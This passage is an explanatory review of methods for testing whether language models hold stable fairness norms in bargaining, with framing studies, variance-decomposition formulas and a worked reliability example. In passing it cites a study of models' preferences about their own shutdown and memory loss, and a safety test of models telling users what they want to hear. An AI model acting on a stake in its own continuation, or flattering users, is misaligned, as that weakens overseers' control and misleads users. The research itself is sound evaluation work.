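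They did compare pairs of copies with pairs of different models, and found that using the same model on both sides didn't change efficiency. If different models often had rival principles, mixed pairs should have failed or haggled more. This is some evidence against rival principles playing a large role, but it's fairly weak because demanding models can also fail against their own copies.

One result might fit a clash of norms. When each player knew how quickly the money lost value for the other, efficiency was 1.2 to 2.9 points lower than when they didn't, depending on whether they could send messages and whether they knew the deadline. Similarly, in the lottery ticket experiments with people, bargains failed most often when both sides knew enough to apply more than one norm. The extra information here also gives the players a second way to define an equal split, because equal shares of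 the money may be worth different amounts to Alice and Bob by the time they agree. But each player also learns how impatient the other is, which could encourage the more patient one to hold out, and that would have the same effect on efficiency.

A deadline had a slightly larger effect. Efficiency was about 3 to 4 points lower when players knew they had 12 rounds than when they had many more and didn't know the limit. Even players who shared the same fairness principle may have needed more time, or may have waited for the other side to give in at the last moment.

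A later study used some of the same games to test how well language models predict people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an aligned version that its developer had trained further to give answers that people approve of. The models estimated how likely a person was to accept each offer, and the researchers compared these estimates with 1,788 real decisions. The table shows how often each kind of model made the better predictions at each stake, after the researchers removed pairs that predicted poorly or didn't give usable answers:

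| Amount to divide | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 73 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 69 | 4 |
| $1 million | 62 | 2 |

The base models' advantage hardly depends on the amount at stake. None of the models was bargaining, so the study gives no agreement rates, and this result doesn't mean that either kind of model would demand the same share at each stake.

It does suggest another way for bargains to fail. The aligned models predicted people better than the base models in 61 of 93 pairs in the first round, but the base models did better in 82 of 86 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that aligned models are biased towards predicting socially approved behavior, and so underestimate how much people retaliate or respond to what has already happened. An agent with that bias could make an offer that it predicts an annoyed opponent will accept, and be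 refused, even if both sides agreed completely about what was fair. Whether this causes impasses between language models is unknown, because the study tested only predictions about people, and aligned models may predict each other more easily.

### Has anyone varied the frame and counted the breakdowns?

No study from 2026 appears to vary the currency, wording, order or story of a bargain between different models and also report how often the bargain breaks down. Each of the experiments above has only part of that design:

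| Study | Do different models meet? | What changes in the description? | Are breakdowns reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | Yes, for 16 of 25 models | Nothing at scale | No |
| Ali | No | A count of the groups that gain | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | No | Nothing relevant to framing | Refused trades only |
| Shapira and colleagues (GLEE) | Yes | The amount | Only as part of efficiency |

Ali's experiment comes closest. It recorded the result of every vote under two descriptions of the same payoffs, which makes it possible to identify the cause of most of its impasses. To study norms with this method, researchers would need to put different models in the three roles and drop the instruction to maximise the group's payoff. They could then see whether a model ever rejects a plan as an unfair division even though the plan benefits its own group, which never happened in Ali's games with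 Qwen.

Ferraz, Oláh and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, collected about 400,000 decisions in the ultimatum game from 17 open models. They prompted the models to adopt personalities with different levels of the Dark Factor, a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. The personality changed how responders wrote about fairness when they explained their decisions, but had little effect on what they decided. Two agents could appeal to different principles in their messages and still accept the same offers, so an evaluator who sorted failed bargains by what the agents wrote about fairness would find disagreements that had no effect on the outcome.

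Ferraz and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found that it made very little difference. At least in that game, variation in the models' choices came mostly from something other than random sampling.

The small GPT-4o pilot and the study of driving agents also recorded breakdowns under different prompts, but neither fills the gap. In the pilot, one model played both sides. The driving study changed the agents' objectives, and agents with aggressive objectives should fail to agree more often even if their norms are stable.

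## How can the reliability of a model's fairness norm be tested?

A measurement is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it under different but equally acceptable conditions. A test of a model's fairness norm should therefore vary the unit, wording and order of the prompt, not just repeat one prompt many times. An evaluator who also wants to know whether the norm explains the model's impasses could proceed in six steps:

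1. Decide which frames are equivalent, and write down why.
2. Give every model every frame, several times.
3. Check each model for shifts between frames.
4. Estimate how much of the variation in demands comes from the models, the frames, the interaction between them and chance.
5. Let the models bargain, and try to predict the impasses from demands measured in the same frame and in other frames.
6. Rerun the failed bargains in equivalent frames and with the roles swapped.

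Researchers have used most of these steps to measure other things about language models, such as their safety or preferences, but apparently not to measure how the models bargain.

### Which frames count as equivalent?

By the earlier criterion, two frames are equivalent under a norm if the facts the norm relies on are the same in both, so which frames are equivalent depends on the norm the evaluator is testing for.

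Methodologists disagree about how much a prompt can change before it becomes a different measuring instrument. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on grading language learners' writing with language models, allows changes to the order of the scoring criteria, the model's assigned role and the output format. But Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires the answer format to stay the same. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set the narrowest limits in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They allow only typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and treat a restructured prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test.

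The narrow definition suits an evaluator who will always use the same prompt. But users write their own prompts for a bargaining agent, so testing the agent requires neutral paraphrases that vary about as much as real prompts do.

A single faulty frame can make models seem much more sensitive to framing than they are. In a study by Messing, models took a multiple-choice exam with five versions of the prompt. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers to it were cut off. Across the other four versions, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3%, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the wording's share of the variance to 70%. In a bargaining test, the same thing could happen if one frame led some models to state the share they would give instead of the share they would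 keep.

The format of the answer can affect the measurement. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open ones, so the difference could come from the scoring. An evaluator can avoid confusing the effects of format and framing by asking for demands in the same format in every frame and testing the effect of format separately.

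Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the prompts are equivalent before anyone collects data. For a fairness test, it would help if these experts held different norms, because someone who favours equal division may not notice that a frame makes one party sound needier.

### Crossing models, frames and runs

Every model should answer every frame, since otherwise a difference between two models could come from their different prompts. Eight models, ten frames and five runs per frame make 400 answers, each from a fresh conversation. If the problem has two roles, such as a larger and a smaller contributor, each model should answer in both.

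Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used a similar design to study models' preferences about their own treatment. Eight models judged 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, through five kinds of question, such as choosing between two outcomes or giving the rate at which the model would trade one for another. Hung ran the full set of questions five times, finishing each round before starting the next, so that if the money ran out, the data would be missing whole rounds instead of scattered answers.

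Claude still gave usable answers to only 63% of the questions, mainly because of refusals and malformed answers, and Hermes 3 to only 37%. Hung's analysis needed a score in every cell, so the main results leave out both models and Llama. Other statistical methods can handle missing answers, but they don't solve the problem if the answers aren't missing at random. A model that refuses to make demands in some frames may also behave differently from other models in the remaining frames. The evaluator should therefore report the refusals for each model and frame.

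### Checking each model for shifts

An evaluator running a strict invariance test, like the one Han and colleagues ran on the scale of payoffs, should choose a margin in advance and check whether the data rule out a shift larger than that. By the usual standard, they do if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small sample can easily miss a real shift.

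The evaluator can base the margin on the bargain. If two models' average claims leave 4% of the money unclaimed, a rise of 2 points in both claims would leave nothing unclaimed, so a margin of 2 points would be sensible. Suppose a model's demands in a single frame have a standard deviation of 4 points. With five runs per frame, the difference between two frames has a standard error of 4 × √(2/5), or about 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm that the difference is within 2 points. With 50 runs per frame, the standard error is 0.8 points and the interval extends 1.3 points either side of the observed difference, so the model passes if that difference is below about 0.7 points. Strict tests need many more runs than the rest of the procedure, so the evaluator may want to reserve them for a few important pairs of frames.

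Each model needs its own test, because averages can miss large differences between models. Gringras also compared models answering directly with models inside scaffolds, programs that turn a model into an agent by, for instance, splitting up its task. For two of the three scaffolds, the average effect on safety was within a margin of 2 points set in advance. With the third scaffold, on questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower than when it answered directly, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

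Sometimes a change of format affects the strength of a preference but not its direction. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that make bookings, found that models preferred better reviews in every format and lower prices in all but one case, and that the format mostly changed how strong these preferences were. This is reassuring if the question is whether an agent likes low prices, but less so in bargaining, where claims of 55% and 65% both favour the agent's own side but the second will cause more impasses.

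### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures how well a score from one set of conditions represents the scores from all acceptable conditions. It splits the variance in scores by source, then uses the result to predict how reliable other designs would be. In Kishore's tutorial, language models grade learners' texts, and the texts are what is being measured. A test of fairness norms measures the models themselves, and the frames and runs are the conditions.

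The demand in one answer is again the sum of a model's average, a frame main effect, a model-by-frame interaction and sampling noise. Let σ_M², σ_F², σ_G² and σ_ε² be the variances of these four parts. If the evaluator averages each model's demands over n_F frames with n_R runs in each, the reliability for comparing models is

relative reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_G²/n_F + σ_ε²/(n_F·n_R)).

This is the share of the variance between the models' averages that reflects lasting differences between the models. The frame main effect doesn't appear because it moves all the models together and so leaves their ranking alone. It does affect how much each model demands, which is why there is a second formula:

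absolute reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_F²/n_F + σ_G²/n_F + σ_ε²/(n_F·n_R)).

Take an invented example in which the variances, in squared percentage points, are 36 for the model, 25 for the frame, 64 for the interaction and 16 for the noise. The standard deviations are then 6, 5, 8 and 4 points. An evaluator can recover these variances from the mean squares of a standard analysis of variance. A mean square measures how much a set of averages differs, on a scale where it would equal the noise variance if nothing but noise were at work. With eight models, ten frames and five runs, the expected mean squares are:

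| Source | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Models | σ_ε² + 5σ_G² + 50σ_M² | 2,136 |
| Frames | σ_ε² + 5σ_G² + 40σ_F² | 1,336 |
| Interaction | σ_ε² + 5σ_G² | 336 |
| Repeated runs | σ_ε² | 16 |

The noise variance is 16, the interaction variance is (336 − 16)/5 = 64, the frame variance is (1,336 − 336)/40 = 25, and the model variance is (2,136 − 336)/50 = 36. Real data would give only estimates of these values.

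With one frame and one run, relative reliability is

36 / (36 + 64 + 16) = 0.31,

and absolute reliability is

36 / (36 + 25 + 64 + 16) = 0.26.

The same variances predict the reliability of other designs:

| Frames | Runs per frame | Answers per model | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
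| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Repeating one prompt 50 times hardly helps, while 12 frames with one run each do as well as 10 frames with five runs each. But with only one run per frame, the interaction can't be separated from the noise. A sensible compromise is a small pilot with several runs per frame to estimate the variances, followed by a main study with more frames and fewer runs per frame. Messing also recommends a small pilot.

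Repeated runs can make a norm look far more reliable than it is. In the example, two runs of the same prompt would correlate at (36 + 64)/(36 + 64 + 16) = 0.86 across models, because the interaction is the same in both runs and so looks like a property of the model. Kishore shows the same effect in simulated data, where repeated runs of one prompt agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the relative reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as acceptable.

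More data from one prompt can make the conclusion worse. With one frame and 50 runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the observed average, but it would contain the model's average across frames only about 9% of the time. Messing found a less severe version of this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When one language model with one prompt replaced the voters, the 95% intervals contained the target value 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with fewer.

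Hung's results suggest that the problem can be severe. A single question type, asked once, measured a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes with a reliability of only 0.05. Five types, asked five times each, reached 0.35. Doubling the number of repeats would have raised this to 0.38, while doubling the number of question types would have raised it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 types. Hung's question types differ more than most paraphrases of a bargaining problem would, so these figures don't directly predict the reliability of fairness norms.

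Hung also checked how much the question type would seem to matter if it had no effect. In 200 simulated studies where each model had one fixed set of preferences, the question type still appeared to account for 28% of the differences between models on average, and rarely more than 37%. In the real data, the figure was 88%. An evaluator of fairness norms could run the same check with simulated models that each follow a fixed rule.

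One step in Hung's method, rescaling the scores, wouldn't suit bargaining. The five question types gave scores in different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores to have the same average and spread under each type. Bargaining demands are already percentages of a total, and rescaling them would remove the differences in level that determine whether two demands add up to more than that total.

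### Why the level of demands matters

An impasse depends on the sum of the two demands, so a frame that raises both makes impasses more likely even if the models' ranking stays the same. Relative reliability does not reflect such a shift, so an evaluator who wants to predict impasses needs absolute reliability.

Even absolute reliability can mislead, because it depends on how much the models differ. If the model variance in the example were 4 instead of 36, the absolute reliability of ten frames with five runs would fall from 0.80 to 0.30, although the test would measure each model's average just as precisely. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar contrast in models' brand recommendations. Five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question. Reporting the error in percentage points as well is safer.

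With ten frames and five runs, the error variance of a model's average demand is 25/10 + 64/10 + 16/50 = 9.22, so the standard error is about 3 points. The average norm is fairly precise. But a real bargain happens in one frame, where the demand varies around that average with a standard deviation of

√(25 + 64 + 16) ≈ 10 points.

Testing more frames makes the average more precise but does not reduce this figure, because the figure describes the model's behaviour rather than the evaluator's uncertainty.

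For example, suppose two models each claim 45% on average and bargain in the same frame. Their average claims leave 10 points unclaimed. The variance of the sum of their claims is 4 × 25 + 2 × 64 + 2 × 16 = 260, so the standard deviation is about 16 points. About 27% of their bargains therefore fail, even though the evaluator knows both averages exactly.

Measuring what a model demands under one particular prompt is much easier. If a company will deploy an agent with a fixed template, the frame effect and the interaction are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and only the noise of 4 points counts as error. The result doesn't show what the model would demand under other templates.

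### Predicting the impasses

The next step is to let the models bargain and check whether the demands they made in the test predict which bargains fail. The evaluator should make one set of predictions from demands measured in the same frame as the bargain, and another from demands measured only in other, equivalent frames.

In the example of two models that each claim 45% on average, someone who knew only those averages would always predict agreement and be right in 73% of bargains. Someone who knew what each model typically demands in the frame being used would be right in about 91%. That gap would suggest that the demands depend on the frame. If both sets of predictions did equally well, and clearly better than chance, the models would probably have stable norms. If both did badly, what a model says it would claim may not match what it demands when bargaining.

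A norm that predicts a model's answers to more questions of the same sort may still fail to predict how it negotiates. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to seven models' choices in each of four domains, such as countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, and at least 89% for every model and domain. But the paper's main finding is a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

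*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences once from a set of fifteen choice tests and once from how the model plays a game, using the same utility function for both so that the estimates can be compared. It also allows for occasional random answers, so that a random answer doesn't count as a change in preference. An evaluator could estimate a model's fairness norm in the same way, once from choice tests and once from bargaining. The evaluator could also ask each model what it expects the other side to claim, to avoid mistaking a change in expectations for a change in its norm.

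### Rerunning the bargains that failed

Finally, the evaluator reruns each failed bargain several times in the original frame and in equivalent ones. In the example, about three quarters of the failed bargains would fail again in the same frame, but only 27% would fail in a new one. Two models with stable but incompatible claims would fail to agree nearly every time, whatever the frame.

Some failed bargains would succeed on a second try even if nothing had changed, because chance pushed the demands up the first time. The evaluator should therefore rerun some successful bargains as well. If the pairs that failed before still fail more often in new frames than the pairs that succeeded, the difference must come from something about the pairs, since the original frame and the original chance variation no longer affect the results.

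Swapping the roles can separate a model's fairness norm from a bias towards its own side. Suppose A contributed $25 and B contributed $75 of the $100 to be divided, and a model claims $40 as A but $70 as B. If the bias is equally large in both roles, each claim is $5 above the share the model considers fair. Its norm would then be $35 for A and $65 for B, which lies between equal and proportional division. Two copies of this model would claim $110 in total and fail to agree, despite having the same norm. Self-play would reveal this failure, but the claims from both roles are needed to explain it.

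### Is there a stable norm to measure?

The procedure assumes that a model might have a stable norm underneath its varying answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question a similar assumption about cultural values. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Then they reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

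The models were also inconsistent when they didn't have to state their values. Khan and colleagues had them judge 600 pairs of cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences changed on some cultural dimensions, though not all, when they had to give reasons, rate the letters separately instead of comparing them, or act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

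In one experiment, GPT-4o compared saving lives in different countries. It chose the neutral midpoint every time on a five-point scale, but preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The four-point result resembles a finding in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which used forced choices between two options to argue that models have coherent values, including unequal values for lives in different countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) later tested 24 models and found that, when neutral answers were allowed, the models gave them to between 48 and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

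One defence of forced choice is that a neutral answer isn't necessarily more revealing than a forced choice. A model may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer, yet still favour one option when a task requires a choice. A bargaining agent has to name a figure, so this tendency matters even if the agent would call the options equal when allowed to. A weaker defence is that a model without a preference may always pick the first option, so averaging over both orders correctly gives a tie. That doesn't explain Khan and colleagues' result, because they compared each pair of countries in both orders and still found a hierarchy.

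*Utility Engineering* also supports its claim with evidence of stability. It measured how much a model values many outcomes, and found high correlations between the results when it changed the language, syntax, framing, option labels or context. The study measured something different from Khan and colleagues, so its results don't necessarily contradict theirs. Adding the same amount to every answer leaves a correlation unchanged. If a model claims 40, 50 and 60% of three sums in one frame and 50, 60 and 70% in another, the correlation is perfect, but two such models together claim 20 points more in the second frame. High correlations are therefore evidence of relative reliability but can't establish absolute reliability.

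Hung's results suggest another part of the answer. One of the five question types used the forced-choice prompt from *Utility Engineering* word for word. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those from asking the models to predict their own choice. But they had no clear relation to the results of two tests that measured how much of an outcome a model would accept in exchange for points, with correlations of 0.01 and −0.29. So preferences can be stable across versions of one question and still change when the type of question does. (Hung notes that an error in the direction of one scale could explain the negative figure, though not the one near zero.)

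Khan and colleagues accept that models' values may be stable in some circumstances, and recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and actively look for changes that would overturn their results. A bargaining test could also ask each model for the range of splits it considers acceptable. If the range is 40 to 60%, a move from 45 to 55% may reflect indifference between splits that the same norm allows rather than a change of norm, though it can still cause an impasse.

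### Stable answers that reveal little

A model that always claims half would pass every invariance test in a symmetric game, but passing wouldn't show which norm it follows, if any. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem when models repeatedly sorted a set of values. Two Qwen models gave the same order every time, but according to the paper, even perfectly repeatable answers may not meaningfully resemble how people's values fit together.

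Agreement between models doesn't show that their fairness norm is reliable. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with expert raters, and using only the ratings that all of them shared worsened the match with pupils' learning. Likewise, if ten models all claim half, they may have learned the same stock answer from similar training data.

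An evaluator can fix this by varying the two sides' contributions, so that equal and proportional division give different splits, and checking whether the model's split changes. The evaluator can then score each model on how far its splits move from equal towards proportional division, and calculate the reliability of that score instead of the raw demand. If a model still claims half in every version, that is much stronger evidence of a norm of equality than the same claim in the symmetric game.

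### A moral choice in the method

Deciding which frames are equivalent is partly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks need matters may object to treating $10 and $10,000 as the same problem, while someone who believes in equal shares won't. If the evaluator treats two frames as equivalent when the difference matters under the model's norm, a principled change in the model's answer will count as unreliability. But leaving out every disputed frame may make the norm look more stable than it is.

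Analysis can show how much the results depend on this disagreement, even if it can't settle it. Hung had a similar problem with four of the 15 outcomes, which didn't fit one of the question types well, and committed in advance to reporting the results with and without them. With all 15 outcomes, 88% of the models' differences depended on the question type, compared with 78% without those four. An evaluator of fairness norms could likewise publish one result for the frames that every major norm treats as equivalent, and another for each wider list of frames.

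### Few models and frequent updates

Estimates of how much models differ are imprecise when few models are tested. In the worked example, ten frames with five runs give a relative reliability of 0.84. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.96, and with five models from about 0.50 to 0.98. Gringras, who tested six models, estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. More runs won't fix this imprecision, and there may not be many more models worth testing.

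The uncertainty matters most for general claims about how much language models differ. An evaluator who only wants to know whether two particular agents will agree can estimate each agent's average demand and how much its demands vary across frames, without knowing how much models differ in general.

Any result also applies only to the versions tested. Hung tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, that share a base model but had different later training. Their preferences hardly correlated (0.05), although this is weak evidence because so many of Hermes's answers were unusable. If later training can change a model's preferences that much, an update could change its fairness norm too. Kishore advises researchers to record version identifiers and dates and to keep the raw answers. Żatuchin notes that a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the version number, and recommends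 comparing answers from different periods. A company could rerun a few frames regularly and repeat the full test whenever the demands change by more than the margin it chose at the start.
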